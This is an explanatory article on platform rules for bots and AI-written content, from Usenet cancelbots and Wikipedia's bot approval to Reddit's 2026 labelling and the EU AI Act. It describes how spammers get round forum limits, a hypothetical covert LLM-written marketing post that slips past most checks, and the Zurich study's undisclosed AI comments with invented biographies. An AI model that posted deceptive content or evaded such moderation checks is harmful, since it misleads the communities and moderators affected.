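# Rules for bots and AI-generated content on online forums and social platforms, from Usenet to 2026

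## What the rules cover and who makes them

Online forums and social platforms have rules about bots, which are programs that post, and rules about AI-generated text and media. People often confuse the two. The rules about bots are much older. Users of Usenet, a network of discussion groups that predates the web, were arguing over runaway bots in 1993. Wikipedia's editors later began to require permission to run a bot on the encyclopedia, and social platforms began to label bot accounts. Most rules about AI-written text date from after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Since August 2026, European Union law has also required labels on some AI-generated material.

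Much of the difficulty in reading these rules comes from loosely used words, especially "bot". A bot is a program that posts, edits or otherwise acts on a site without a person deciding each action. It need not involve AI. For example, a twenty-line script that posts the same reminder under every new thread is a bot. An automated account is one on which a bot performs all or most of the actions. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the bot and is responsible for what it does.

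A large language model (LLM) is an AI system, such as the one behind ChatGPT or Claude, that produces text in response to instructions. AI-written text is text whose wording came mainly from an LLM, whoever posts it. AI-assisted text is text that a person wrote and then corrected, translated or polished with an LLM. An AI agent is an LLM-based system that chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as browsing, posting and replying. An agent left to run an account is therefore also a bot, but a person who pastes a paragraph from ChatGPT into a forum is not.

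AI-written and AI-assisted text differ by degree, and communities draw the line between them in different places. LessWrong, a discussion forum known for long essays, asks contributors not to submit unedited or lightly edited LLM output. They may use AI as a writing or research assistant if they add significant value of their own and vouch for everything in the result. The moderators of r/opensource, a Reddit forum for open-source software, stopped trying to make the distinction. According to Zorz (2026), in *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them*, they told people who don't speak English to find another community, because moderators "cannot distinguish between AI-written and AI-translated" posts. Someone who writes a post in Portuguese and has an LLM translate it into English has produced AI-assisted text by the definition above. But every English word came from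 the model, and a moderator who sees only the English can't easily tell that a person wrote the original.

### The account and the text

Most of these rules depend on who or what operates the account and who or what wrote the text. Each can be a person or a machine, independently of the other, which gives four combinations.

| | A person composed the text | An LLM composed the text |
|---|---|---|
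| **A person operates the account** | A gardener types a reply about tomato blight | The gardener asks ChatGPT for a reply and pastes it in |
| **A program operates the account** | A bot posts a fixed reminder, which its operator wrote once, under every new thread | An AI agent reads new threads, picks some, composes replies and posts them |

Before LLMs, moderators could rely almost entirely on whether an account was a bot. A bot could only repeat or recombine text its operator had supplied, so repetition and speed tended to give it away, and dealing with the account also dealt with the text. This is no longer enough, because a rule against bots doesn't cover the gardener who uses ChatGPT, and a rule against AI-written text doesn't cover the reminder bot.

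An account that carries both a person's posts and a program's can be hard to classify. Reddit encourages people who automate anything to keep a separate account for it, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026).

Rules about bots are easily confused with rules about AI. One example comes from r/MealPrepSunday, a subreddit, which is a Reddit community with its own rules and moderators, usually volunteers, who enforce them. Its rule headed "No bots" says "All bots are banned unless the bot provides exceptional value" to the community. Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues (2025) found the rule while surveying subreddit rules about AI for *AI Rules?*. They were using an LLM to sort the rules and had checked a sample by hand. The LLM classified "No bots" as a rule about AI, but the human coders did not. The researchers sided with the human coders and added the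 case to the model's instructions with an explanation: "This rule bans bots, not AI. Bots are not necessarily AI."

This distinction matters when someone has to apply the rule. A member who pastes in a ChatGPT recipe has not broken it, but a simple script that replies to each recipe with a calorie count has, even though it uses no AI, unless the moderators think the count is useful. The confusion also muddles accusations. If a user calls another a bot because a comment sounds like ChatGPT, the accused can truthfully deny being a bot, and perhaps even disprove it, without anyone learning whether ChatGPT wrote the comment.

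Some communities combine the two ideas in one phrase. One rule in the survey by Lloyd and colleagues threatens a ban for "Karma-farming with ChatGPT bots" (karma is Reddit's score of the votes a user has received). Read literally, the rule covers only the bottom right corner of the table, though whoever wrote it may well have meant it to cover more.

Some rules about AI restrict the subject of a post, regardless of who or what wrote or posted it. The r/opensource ban applies to any project that "uses AI, is made by AI, or is intended for AI". A developer who writes an announcement without AI and posts it by hand still breaks that rule if the software uses AI.

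### Platform, community and law

A single post can fall under rules from three sources. The company or foundation that runs the platform sets terms for every account. Communities within the platform add their own rules. Legislatures impose duties on platforms, companies that make AI systems, and some people who publish those systems' output. On a small independent forum, the owner is often also the moderator, so the first two sources are not always distinct.

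Reddit has all three, and it splits the two questions between them fairly cleanly. Its platform rules deal with the account. PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026) dates the current approach to an announcement of 25 March 2026 headlined "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)". Accounts that use automation in permitted ways get an [App] label, and an account that behaves suspiciously may have to confirm that a person is behind it. Social Media Today reported that Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, named AI agents among the things that could prompt such a request.

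Reddit's policies do not prohibit using AI to write posts or comments, but moderators may set their own rules for their subreddits, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026). One salsa community in the survey by Lloyd and colleagues accepts AI-written recipes as long as the member makes the salsa and posts a real photograph of it. Many other communities forbid all AI-generated content.

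Volunteers write the rules of each Reddit community, but Reddit's sitewide rules require users to follow them, and also prohibit spamming. Company staff enforce the sitewide policy and moderators enforce their own community's rules, according to Reddit's *AB 587 Terms of Service Report* (2024), a filing under a California law on social media companies' terms.

A well-known case from April 2025 concerned a subreddit's rule against AI-generated comments. Without telling users, researchers at the University of Zurich had tested LLM-written comments on r/changemyview, where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. The programmer Simon Willison, who wrote about the case on his weblog, was struck that the comments included biographical details of people who never existed. In the statement he reproduced, the researchers apologised for breaking "the community rules against AI-generated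 comments" and argued that the study was important enough to justify it.

The law covers less than news coverage sometimes implies. The main European provision is Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, in force since 2 August 2026. It covers deepfakes, text on matters of public interest, and systems that generate synthetic content, according to *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* (2026), a summary by the law firm Reed Smith. Under the European Commission's guidelines, companies need not label every text they make with AI. Grosereanu (2026) reported in *Firmele nu trebuie să eticheteze orice text făcut cu AI* that the duty applies to AI text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, and that even some of this text is exempt. The duty presumably does not cover a ChatGPT reply about tomato blight.

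Where the layers overlap, the strictest rule applies. A subreddit can add to Reddit's restrictions, as r/changemyview did, but it cannot waive them. The salsa community tolerates AI recipes, but a spam bot that posted them there would still break Reddit's rules. Law can also make a platform adopt a measure it would rather avoid. Reddit prefers checks that do not reveal a user's identity, but according to the TechCrunch report, it may have to use government IDs in the UK, Australia and some US states because of local age-verification rules.

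### Six mechanisms and one test case

Whoever writes them, the rules work through a small number of mechanisms:

- A volume limit caps how much an account may post in a given time, or how many copies of one message it may send.
- Approval obliges an operator to get permission before running a bot.
- An account label marks an account as automated.
- A ban on AI-written text forbids posts whose wording came mainly from an LLM, whatever sort of account they come from.
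- A content label marks a particular post as made or altered with AI.
- Human verification checks that a person is present behind an account, with or without learning who that person is.

Suppose an employee of a blender company asks an LLM to write a friendly paragraph recommending the company's blender in the voice of a satisfied owner. The employee then uses a personal Reddit account, several years old, to post it in a thread where someone has asked what to buy. In July 2026 Bloomberg reported a similar problem in a story that Deccan Chronicle carried as *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026). Brands were planting stealth marketing on Reddit so that chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini would mention them. The makers of both chatbots have deals to draw on Reddit's forums, so the employee's paragraph may also reach an audience well beyond the thread.

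A volume limit has no effect here because there is only one post, though it would start to matter if the employee pasted the paragraph into fifty threads. An approval requirement has no effect either, because there is no bot to approve. The account wouldn't get a label, since a person operates it. The missing label doesn't show that a person wrote the recommendation, though a reader might take it that way.

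Human verification would not stop the employee either. Reddit identifies possible bots partly by how quickly an account tries to write or post, according to the report that Slashdot quoted. Pasting is quick, so the employee might conceivably face a check, but would pass it as a person and go on posting.

Of the six mechanisms, only a ban on AI-written text plainly forbids the post. For the ban to have an effect, the subreddit must have adopted one and a moderator must recognise the paragraph as an LLM's work, which is much harder to satisfy than the first condition.

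A content label would also apply if the community required one, but the employee would have to add it, and someone posing as a happy customer has a strong reason not to. The EU's duty to label AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest probably does not cover a blender recommendation. The AI Act separately requires companies that provide generative systems to mark the systems' output in a machine-readable way. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), another law firm's guide, gives 2 December 2026 as the deadline for systems that were on the market before August. The mark would help a moderator only if it survived pasting and any editing, and if Reddit had a tool to detect it.

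So the ban covers the post, a content label might, and the other four mechanisms don't because they concern the account. An older rule that has nothing to do with AI may be the most likely to work. Reddit treats covert marketing as spam, so a moderator who notices that the account keeps praising one brand can remove the post without deciding whether a person or an AI wrote it.

Suppose the employee instead hands the account to an AI agent told to find threads about kitchen equipment and recommend the blender. Readers could see exactly the same paragraph, but the account is now automated. It should therefore carry a label, and a site with an approval system would require permission for it. A request to prove that a person is present might stop the agent, unless the employee steps in to answer. If the agent is active enough, it will also hit volume limits.

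### Timeline

- **March 1993:** A faulty program, written to delete anonymous messages, floods a Usenet group with its own posts.
- **October 2002:** A bot begins adding tens of thousands of articles about US towns to Wikipedia, and editors start to write rules for bots.
- **1 July 2019:** A California law takes effect against using undisclosed bots to deceive people in order to sell them something or influence their vote.
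- **5 December 2022:** Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, temporarily bans answers written with ChatGPT.
- **April 2025:** Users of r/changemyview learn of the University of Zurich experiment.
- **25 March 2026:** Reddit announces labels for automated accounts and human verification for suspicious ones.
- **2 August 2026:** The transparency duties in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act begin to apply.
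- **24 October 2026:** The moderators of r/opensource ban AI projects. Within days, after a backlash, they promise to revisit the rules, as reported by Popular AI (2026), in *Reddit's open-source AI ban is punishing the independent developers*.

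## Limits on automated posting on Usenet, chat networks and early web forums

Some early chat servers banned bots, but Usenet administrators mostly limited how many copies of a message anyone could post, whether by hand or by program, and used bots to delete the excess.

### How a post spread, and how to delete one

Usenet had no owner and no central computer. Users posted messages to discussion groups, called newsgroups, through a local server. Each server passed copies to its neighbours until thousands of servers had one. Each server's administrator decided how long to keep messages and which outside instructions to obey. According to *The Early History of Usenet, Part VI* (2019), the founders knew that the network would need some kind of management and that this would require authentication, but they didn't add any authentication.

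An author who regretted a post could send a cancel message, an ordinary post with an extra line, "Control: cancel", followed by the ID of the unwanted post. The message spread from server to server like any other, and each server that accepted it deleted its copy of the original. As Grossman (1997) explained in *net.wars*, a book about online disputes of the period, a cancel worked even if it reached a server before the original post did.

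Servers normally ignored a cancel message unless it appeared to come from the post's author. Without authentication, anyone with a little technical knowledge could forge the author's name and delete a stranger's posts from much of Usenet, so administrators had to decide when that was acceptable. *Cancel Messages* (Skirvin, 1999), a regularly posted list of frequently asked questions, set out the consensus. Authors could cancel their own posts, and so could their administrators and the moderators of the groups concerned. Anyone else needed one of a few agreed grounds, such as too many copies of a post, the output of a runaway program or a post under a forged name.

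### Three cases from 1993 and 1994

Richard Depew, a Usenet user in Ohio, objected to a server that let people post anonymously to groups whose readers had not agreed to it. In March 1993 he emailed people who had used it to post to the science groups. Depew (1993) wrote in *Warning to "sci" anonymous posters* that unless the server's operator soon blocked such posts, he would switch on a program called Automated Retroactive Minimal Moderation (ARMM) to cancel them all. He told the recipients, "I have not read your postings", and said he objected only to their anonymity. He promised to exempt any group whose readers voted to accept anonymous posts, and planned to run the program for less than 48 hours as a demonstration.

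On the night of 30 March the program misidentified its own messages as anonymous posts and responded to them, then to its own responses. According to the hacker dictionary's entry *ARMM*, it posted more than 200 messages to the group news.admin.policy, each with longer headers than the one before. Skirvin blamed a spelling error in the code. In the Wired article *Bots Are Hot!*, Leonard (1996) described a program that only reposted anonymous messages with a warning. He may have been describing a later version, because Depew threatened in his notice to cancel anonymous messages.

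Usenet rejected the plan. A contributor to a cryptography mailing list, who signed as mbh, recalled that Depew was "promptly beaten down by the net". Depew still used bots, however, and by 1999, according to Skirvin, he was the main person cancelling binaries (files such as pictures) posted to text-only groups. Administrators widely accepted these cancellations because they depended on a file's size, not on who had sent it.

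The next dispute concerned posts signed "Serdar Argic", which flooded history and culture groups in 1993 and early 1994. They claimed that Armenians had massacred millions of Turks, reversing the facts of the Armenian genocide. Argic replied to almost any message that mentioned Turkey or Armenia, even when "turkey" meant the bird. Leonard reported a reply to someone whose message mentioned turkey only in the signature, in the phrase "turkey casserole".

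Most readers concluded that a program was searching for keywords and filling in a template, but nobody proved it. In *Net.Legends.FAQ*, DeLaney (1994) thought a small group might be maintaining the script. Leonard noted that the operators of such bots mixed in their own posts to mislead anyone trying to expose them.

The usual remedy was to complain to the poster's administrator, but that failed because Argic seemed to be both the administrator and the only user of the site. Armeniapedia's *Serdar Argic*, which reprints an account from a few years later, says that petitioners then turned to UUNET, a large commercial provider through which the posts reached the rest of Usenet. UUNET was reluctant to take responsibility for a site that was not its direct customer.

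Some readers set up a newsgroup, alt.cancel.bots, to carry cancel messages for Argic's posts, so that a server could remove the posts by subscribing to the group. Members of soc.history, where ordinary conversation had almost stopped, founded a second history group where a moderator had to approve every post. Argic disappeared in April 1994. A UUNET representative said only that the site linking Argic to its network had not existed there since that month, so it is unclear whether anyone enforced a rule.

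That same month, on 12 April, two Arizona lawyers, Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, advertised their services to people entering the US green card lottery, which charged no fee. Their program posted the advertisement separately to every newsgroup they could find, about 10,000 by Grossman's count, instead of cross-posting it as a single message that appears in several groups. A server stores a cross-posted message once, and most newsreader programs hide it from a user who has already seen it in another group. The separate copies took up about 15 megabytes on every server, when all of Usenet produced roughly 40 megabytes a day, and readers saw the same advertisement in group after group.

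So many people complained by email that they repeatedly crashed the servers of the lawyers' internet provider. Rahul Dhesi, a long-standing Usenet user, wrote a cancelbot, a program that sends cancel messages for posts matching a pattern, to remove the advertisement. An anonymous person or group called Cancelmoose began cancelling other mass postings in the same way. In a San Francisco Examiner story that Smith (1996) copied to a mailing list as *Cancelbots in the news*, a policy analyst described the green card affair as the first time anyone had realised that such messages could be cancelled. Depew had already threatened to cancel other people's posts by program in 1993, but many administrators did not approve of the practice until 1994.

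According to the *news.admin.net-abuse FAQ* (Southwick, 1996), the charter of news.admin.net-abuse.misc, a group founded to discuss net abuse, listed "roboposting" as a possible abuse where it involved "large numbers of postings". This was narrower than a ban on bots, which would have covered Depew's and the lawyers' programs but also forbidden Dhesi's script. A ban would also have been hard to apply to Argic, whom nobody could show to be a bot.

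### The Breidbart Index

To say how many postings were too many, administrators adopted a formula by Seth Breidbart. The Breidbart Index adds up, over all copies of a message, the square root of the number of newsgroups that each copy went to. For *m* copies, with copy *i* going to *nᵢ* groups:

$$BI = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \sqrt{n_i}$$

Usenet administrators measured excessive posting with the Breidbart Index, which took the square root of the number of newsgroups each copy of a message was posted to and added the results. If the index reached 20 within 45 days, anyone could cancel the messages. *Current Spam thresholds and guidelines* (Skirvin and Lewis, 1998) gives the example of two copies, one posted to 9 groups and one to 16, which have an index of 3 + 4 = 7.

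| Copies | Groups per copy | Groups reached | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 and 16 | 25 | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 36 | 4 × 3 = 12 |
| 9 | 4 | 36 | 9 × 2 = 18 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 20 × 1 = 20 |
| 1 | 400 | 400 | 20 |

The last row is theoretical, because Usenet software could not cross-post to 400 groups. The square root was meant to encourage cross-posting, which put less load on servers and annoyed readers less than separate copies did. Someone who sends each copy to *k* groups hits the limit after 20/√*k* copies, which together reach 20√*k* groups. Posting separately to each group therefore hits the limit at 20 groups, whereas four copies to 25 groups each reach 100. The green card advertisement, at one copy for each of 10,000 groups, would have scored 10,000.

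Skirvin and Lewis counted messages as copies if they were "substantively identical", which included posts with small changes for each group and any posts advertising the same service. On that definition, fifty differently worded advertisements for one blender would still be fifty copies. The 45 days were a sliding window, so a poster who had crossed the limit couldn't start afresh the next day. Further copies could still be cancelled unless the poster made an obvious effort to stop, including a public promise.

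The threshold of 20 was a compromise. Dhesi wanted to act against more than five separate postings of the same material in ten days. Cancelmoose refused to name any number, expecting people to post one copy fewer. Southwick called 20 approximate and warned that a couple of 19-post incidents would lower it sharply. Skirvin and Lewis described a stricter experimental index, which averaged the sum of the square roots with the total number of groups. It scored the example of one copy posted to 9 groups and another to 16 as 16 instead of 7, but cancellers did not use it to decide what to delete.

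All of these versions applied regardless of what a message was about or whether a person or a program posted it. Skirvin and Lewis insisted that an advertisement, an insult and an appeal for a good cause all had the same allowance. Someone who pasted the same complaint into twenty groups by hand reached the limit just as a script did.

A bot that posted modestly broke no rule, and a bot seems to have posted the spam rules too. Skirvin and Lewis's guidelines were due to appear weekly. One copy went to three groups at 00:02:01 on 28 January 2018, more than nineteen years after the last revision, so a scheduled program almost certainly sent it. Seven such weekly copies fit into 45 days and score about 12, well below the limit.

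### Bots as enforcers

Spam cancelling on Usenet became more automated between 1996 and 1999. In January 1996 Southwick called "cancel-bot" a misnomer, because he knew of no program that cancelled posts unattended. A person confirmed that posts were spam and gave their message IDs to a program, which produced the cancels. Under the definition used here, that program would be a tool rather than a bot, since a person decided what to delete. By 1999, Skirvin reported, a bot called Cosmo Roadkill was cancelling most of Usenet's spam by itself.

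The volume of spam explains the change. In June 1997, an advertisement for selling photographs appeared in a group for recovering alcoholics. Chris Lewis, the most prominent canceller of the time and co-author of the guidelines, recorded in a cancel notice reproduced by Skirvin that he had cancelled 503 of that user's copies that day. Across Usenet, cancellers identified about 275,000 spams in October 1996, up from about 100,000 a year earlier, according to Grossman. She thought they mostly kept spam down, but she also described readers picking their way through piles of it in nearly every group. Deleting copies after they had spread did little to discourage spammers, who could post more for almost nothing.

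Cancellers developed rules for their own bots, partly because the bots had interfered with one another. When a mass advertisement for a thigh cream appeared soon after the green card affair, several people independently ran programs to cancel it and caused havoc. Under the conventions that followed, a cancel message's ID was "cancel." followed by the original post's ID, so two cancels of the same post had the same ID and servers treated the second as a duplicate. Cancellers also included their email address in each cancel and were expected to answer complaints.

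Another convention let administrators refuse spam cancels. Every Usenet message lists the servers it has passed through, and servers do not send a message to a machine already on its list. Cancellers added a fictitious server named "cyberspam" to the list in each spam cancel. An administrator could give "cyberspam" as an extra name for the local server, and other servers would not send it the cancels.

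These rules depended on bot operators following them. Cosmo Roadkill's operator, Uncle Roadkill, never answered complaints when the bot made mistakes, and Skirvin reported that people were outraged but described no remedy. Another misconfigured cancelbot had deleted everything posted from Netcom, a large internet provider. Skirvin compared giving someone a cancelbot to handing out "loaded guns with no safeties", and advised anyone who wrote one to test it in a local group first.

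Administrators could impose a harsher measure, the "Usenet Death Penalty", on sites that let their users spam for weeks. After warnings and a public discussion, cancellers deleted every message from the site until the abuse stopped, including messages from customers who had done nothing wrong. According to Skirvin, the threat alone was usually enough to make a provider act.

### Forged cancels and the defences against them

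The same method could delete any post, whatever its Breidbart Index. Over several days in September 1996, unknown people cancelled tens of thousands of messages. According to the Examiner story that Smith copied, the total was above 30,000 and the targets included gay, Jewish, Muslim and feminist discussion groups. The attackers imitated the "cyberspam" convention but used ethnic and homophobic slurs as the names of their fictitious servers. A provider in Oklahoma cut off one customer. Skirvin recorded that Lewis reposted nearly all the lost messages.

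Others cancelled posts to silence particular critics. An anonymous canceller, whom Skirvin and many others linked to the Church of Scientology, removed posts that quoted the church's secret scriptures. A programmer called HipCrime released cancelling software to the public, arguing that "if one may cancel, all may cancel".

Some of the defences were themselves bots:

- **Lazarus** watched for cancels aimed at the Scientology newsgroup and posted a notice of each one, so that the author could post the message again.
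- **Dave the Resurrector** reposted cancelled messages itself, mainly in the groups where administrators discussed abuse.

Such programs could repeat Depew's accident. Homer Smith, who wrote Lazarus, told Leonard that a bot answering spam automatically could end up spamming the whole network with replies to its own messages.

Some administrators ignored cancels, including, according to Skirvin, those at America Online and the Usenet archive Dejanews. This protected their users from forged cancels but left them with the spam that legitimate ones would have removed. Cancelmoose retired from cancelling and promoted NoCeM (pronounced "no see 'em"), a system in which a canceller publishes a signed list of junk messages, and readers and server administrators decide whether to hide them. The signature guarded against forgery, and letting people choose what to hide addressed the complaint that strangers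 were deleting other people's words. Support for NoCeM was growing only slowly when Skirvin described it in 1999, and no method of authenticating cancels was yet in wide use.

### Internet Relay Chat

The claim that early communities banned bots is truer of Internet Relay Chat (IRC), where people type to each other live in channels on networks of linked servers. On EFNet, the main network in the mid-1990s, most server operators disliked bots. Leonard reported that many servers prohibited them, and operators could shut out users they caught running one.

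Yet many channels depended on bots. Whoever created a channel on EFNet received "ops", the power to admit and expel people, and intruders who seized ops could expel everyone else. A guard bot stayed in the channel day and night, detected attempted takeovers and removed the intruder's powers faster than a person could. Other bots kept a list of trusted users while the channel's founder was away, greeted newcomers or ran quizzes.

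The attackers used bots too. Leonard described a raid on a game channel called #riskybus, which began when one server lost its connection to the others. On the isolated server, the raiders' program created users with the same nicknames as the channel's players. IRC does not allow two users to share a nickname, so when the server reconnected, the duplicates knocked the real players off and the raiders took over. A guard bot had been protecting one of the raiders all day.

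Banning bots on one server did little to stop hostile ones, because any other server that permitted them gave them access to all of EFNet. EFNet's operators could not agree on a common technical fix. Channels whose members obeyed their own server's ban also had no bot to protect them.

Some users left for new networks, the most prominent of which was Undernet. It prohibited private guard bots and supplied an official one, a centrally run program called Xbot, which protected channels that people had registered with a committee. Leonard's sources on Undernet said that this had done much to make the network peaceful. The ban was workable there because Xbot did the job of the private bots. Wikipedia also came to depend on bots, but its editors later chose to give individual operators permission to run them instead.

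### Web forums and spambots

Web forums, which spread from the late 1990s, have a simpler structure. Each forum has an owner and keeps its posts in one database, so a moderator can delete a post for everyone without asking thousands of other administrators to cooperate. The owner can also block a post before anyone sees it.

Forums needed that control because spambots, programs that register accounts and post advertising, arrived in large numbers. Many posted links mainly to raise a site's ranking in search engines, which depended partly on how many other pages linked to it. In January 2005 Google and other search companies introduced a tag, "nofollow", that let a site tell search engines to disregard a link. This reduced the reward for spamming, but spambots cost so little to run that even a few clicks from readers could pay for them.

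Most forum owners eventually required registration, usually with a working email address, and many added a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Forum software such as phpBB also let them set a "flood interval", the number of seconds a member must wait between posts. Some owners held a newcomer's first few posts until a moderator approved them, or refused links from accounts with few posts.

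Spammers could easily get around each limit. Free email addresses were easy to get, and a flood interval that slowed one account did not stop a hundred accounts from posting in turn. Holding first posts for approval worked better against crude spambots, but it took up moderators' time and delayed real newcomers, some of whom had joined to ask an urgent question. A patient spammer could also post a few bland replies, wait until the restrictions lapsed and then add the links.

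## Approval before a bot may run: Wikipedia's system

Wikipedia's editors allow some bots because maintaining an encyclopedia involves a lot of repetitive work that a program can do. On the English Wikipedia, nobody may run a bot that edits articles until a committee of volunteers has approved its task. Other language editions set their own rules, and many modelled theirs on the English ones.

### How bulk uploads led to a bot policy

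The earliest automated contributions copied existing reference works. According to Wikipedia's history of its bots, contributors in 2001 and 2002 uploaded hundreds of entries from a Bible dictionary about a century old. The entries were biased and out of date, and some contained faulty links. Editors resolved the problems with the bot's creator on a mailing list and revised their advice to contributors.

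The next dispute, a much larger one, was over rambot, a program that an editor called Ram-Man ran between 18 and 26 October 2002. It inserted US census figures into a template and created about 30,000 articles on American towns. The English Wikipedia had only about 50,000 articles at the time, according to reframetech, a project of the German Bertelsmann Foundation. An error in the source data spoiled about 2,000 of the new articles, which left other editors with extra work. Rambot's edits also swamped Recent Changes, the public list of the latest edits.

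Editors wanted to stop all bot use, at least temporarily. They decided instead to allow bots that met strict conditions, and wrote a bot policy. Ram-Man later joined the committee that applies the policy.

### One application, step by step

The committee is called the Bot Approvals Group and has existed in some form since 2004. The procedure below comes from Wikipedia's bot policy as of May 2024. *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017) describes an application from February 2013 that shows how the procedure works in practice.

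The applicant, Adam Shoreland, ran a bot called Addbot. Each Wikipedia article used to contain a hidden list of links to the same article in other languages. These lists became redundant once a new central database, Wikidata, held the links, and Shoreland wanted Addbot to delete the lists.

An operator must first file a public request that states exactly what the bot will do, how fast and how often it will run, and whether a person will supervise it. Shoreland explained that Addbot would look up each English article in Wikidata, find the links recorded there and remove them from the article. This was the 32nd task he had proposed for the bot, and he had to apply again because permission for one task does not extend to another.

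Members of the group and any other editor can then question the operator, who must show consensus for the task, usually by linking to a discussion. The group often asks operators to notify the people whose pages a bot would affect.

Next, a member of the group normally authorises a short trial. The operator supervises the bot, reviews its edits and fixes any mistakes, while other editors comment on the results. The group can extend the trial if it reveals problems, or skip it when a trusted operator proposes a simple, uncontroversial task.

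The group then approves or declines the task. Shoreland received approval for a full run within two days. He also obtained permission from other language editions and set up a page showing where and when the bot would operate.

The last step for a new bot is the bot flag, which a bureaucrat (an editor who can change the status of accounts) sets at the group's request. The flag relaxes some of the software's limits and hides the bot's edits from the default view of Recent Changes. Hiding the edits prevents the flooding that rambot caused, but fewer people see a bot's mistakes as they happen. The group's review beforehand partly replaces the checking that editors would otherwise do afterwards.

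Approval is not permanent. The policy quotes an editor who compares it to a driving licence, which the authorities can revoke and which doesn't entitle the holder to harm people. Any administrator, a volunteer with the power to block accounts, may block a bot that malfunctions or goes beyond its approved task. Many bots also have a stop button, and any editor can ask for an approval to be reviewed.

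### What operators must accept

To get approval, an operator must show that the bot is harmless and useful, does not waste resources, performs only tasks that have consensus, follows Wikipedia's other policies and explains its edits clearly. Most of these requirements are matters of judgement, but the rules about accounts, liability, tasks and speed are more concrete.

A bot needs its own account, usually with a name ending in "Bot", and its user page must identify the operator's account. The operator has to repair any damage and answer questions promptly and politely. An operator who ignored complaints, as Cosmo Roadkill's operator did on Usenet, could lose approval. Approval also lapses if both the bot and its operator have been inactive for two years.

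Approval covers a specific task. An operator can fix bugs or adjust details freely, but a bot approved to remove deleted categories from articles needs further approval before it starts removing deleted files.

By custom, a bot makes no more than twenty edits a minute without explicit permission, and operators should run non-urgent tasks more slowly so that people can review the edits. Even at twenty a minute, a bot can make 28,800 edits a day. Rambot created 30,000 articles in nine days, which is little more than two a minute if it ran around the clock. A speed limit would not necessarily have prevented the trouble in 2002, which had more to do with faulty data and the number of articles.

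Under a separate rule, anyone who wants to create pages for readers on a large scale, even with a semi-automated tool, must apply to the Bot Approvals Group. Editors never agreed on a definition of "large-scale", though nobody opposed a suggestion of more than 25 or 50 pages. After a discussion in 2022, they also began to require most mass-created articles to cite at least one independent source with substantial coverage of the subject.

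A bot can produce articles faster than people can decide whether anyone needs them, which is one reason for caution. In 2008, ClueBot II wrote about 15,000 short articles on asteroids from a NASA database. Other bots adjusted the articles' tags and links for years. In 2012, editors turned most of the articles into entries in a list because they added nothing to what was already on NASA's website. Wikipedia's guidance page *Bot-created articles* gives comets as an acceptable subject if editors consider the database reliable, each comet merits an article, and the proposal has gone through wide discussion and a trial.

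Other editions decided differently. By 2013, Sverker Johansson's bot, Lsjbot, had created about 454,000 articles on the Swedish Wikipedia, roughly half of the total. Many were about animal and plant species. The bot used data from existing sources and no LLM. Johansson also ran it on the Wikipedia in Cebuano, a Philippine language that is his wife's mother tongue. Wikimedia UK noted that both editions have far more articles than their numbers of speakers would suggest.

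### When approval did not settle the matter

A bot can pass the whole approval process and still upset people. In December 2006, an editor called Hagerman applied to run HagermanBot, which would add missing signatures to comments on discussion pages. Wikipedia's guidelines already asked people to sign their comments, and volunteers had long done this by hand for those who forgot. R. Stuart Geiger, who researches Wikipedia, describes what followed in a chapter of *Critical Point of View* (Institute of Network Cultures, 2011).

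A member of the Bot Approvals Group asked for a demonstration of HagermanBot, put one technical question and approved the bot about 24 hours later. Nobody else took part in the discussion. The bot signed 790 comments on its first day, which annoyed some of the people who had written them. One editor, Sensemaker, preferred to sign with a name but no date or time, and the bot kept adding a second signature underneath. Hagerman agreed to exempt Sensemaker and changed the code within half an hour, but reversed the decision after another editor argued that discussions needed the timestamps.

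Most of the objectors accepted that signatures were useful, but they disliked a program applying an optional guideline instantly and without exception, when volunteers had done so only now and then. Hagerman pointed to the bot's approval, but this did little to persuade people who had never heard of the request. The dispute ended when Hagerman created a list of people whose comments the bot would leave alone.

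Other operators copied the idea. Editors created a tag, "nobots", that anyone could place on a page to tell bots to stay away, and the approvals group began to ask many operators to make their bots obey it. The tag has no technical force, so it works only on bots programmed to look for it. In the same month, an editor released PocKleanBot without seeking approval. It left unsolicited messages asking people to tidy articles they had worked on, and administrators promptly banned it.

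The policy now includes a warning, which fits the case of HagermanBot, that agreement among a few people on a little-read page has often caused controversy once the wider community noticed. Two people discussing a bot for a day can establish through technical review that it does what its operator intends, but not that thousands of others want it to.

### Edits that need judgement

The policy normally bars unsupervised bots from making "context-sensitive changes", meaning edits that a person would ordinarily have to think about, such as spelling corrections. A bot that changes every "recieve" to "receive" will improve most articles, but it will also alter quotations that preserve the original misspelling. Converting American to British English causes similar problems. The operator can't list every exception in advance, and at twenty edits a minute even a low error rate soon produces many mistakes.

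The ban has two exceptions, and both require consensus for the task. An operator may show that no mistakes will occur, for instance by preparing a complete list of the changes before a one-time run. Or the community may agree to let a bot run unsupervised and accept a certain rate of false positives. Bots that revert vandalism fall under the second exception, because vandalism arrives constantly and readers see it until somebody removes it.

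The best known of these is ClueBot NG, which has run since 2010. An earlier version relied on handwritten rules, but ClueBot NG learns from a large set of edits that people have labelled as vandalism or not. For each new edit, one part of the program uses the words to estimate how likely the edit is to be vandalism. A neural network combines this estimate with other features, such as the use of capital letters, to produce a score between 0 and 1. If the score exceeds a threshold, the bot restores the previous version and leaves the editor a message with a way to report a mistake. Further checks make it less likely to revert experienced editors and normally stop it from reverting the same person on the same page twice in a day.

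The bot's operators set the threshold so that it wrongly reverts no more than 0.1% of good edits, and at that setting it catches about 40% of vandalism. An earlier setting allowed 0.25% and caught about 55%. If 10,000 of every 100,000 edits are vandalism, the stricter setting spares up to 135 more good edits but leaves about 1,500 more acts of vandalism for people to find.

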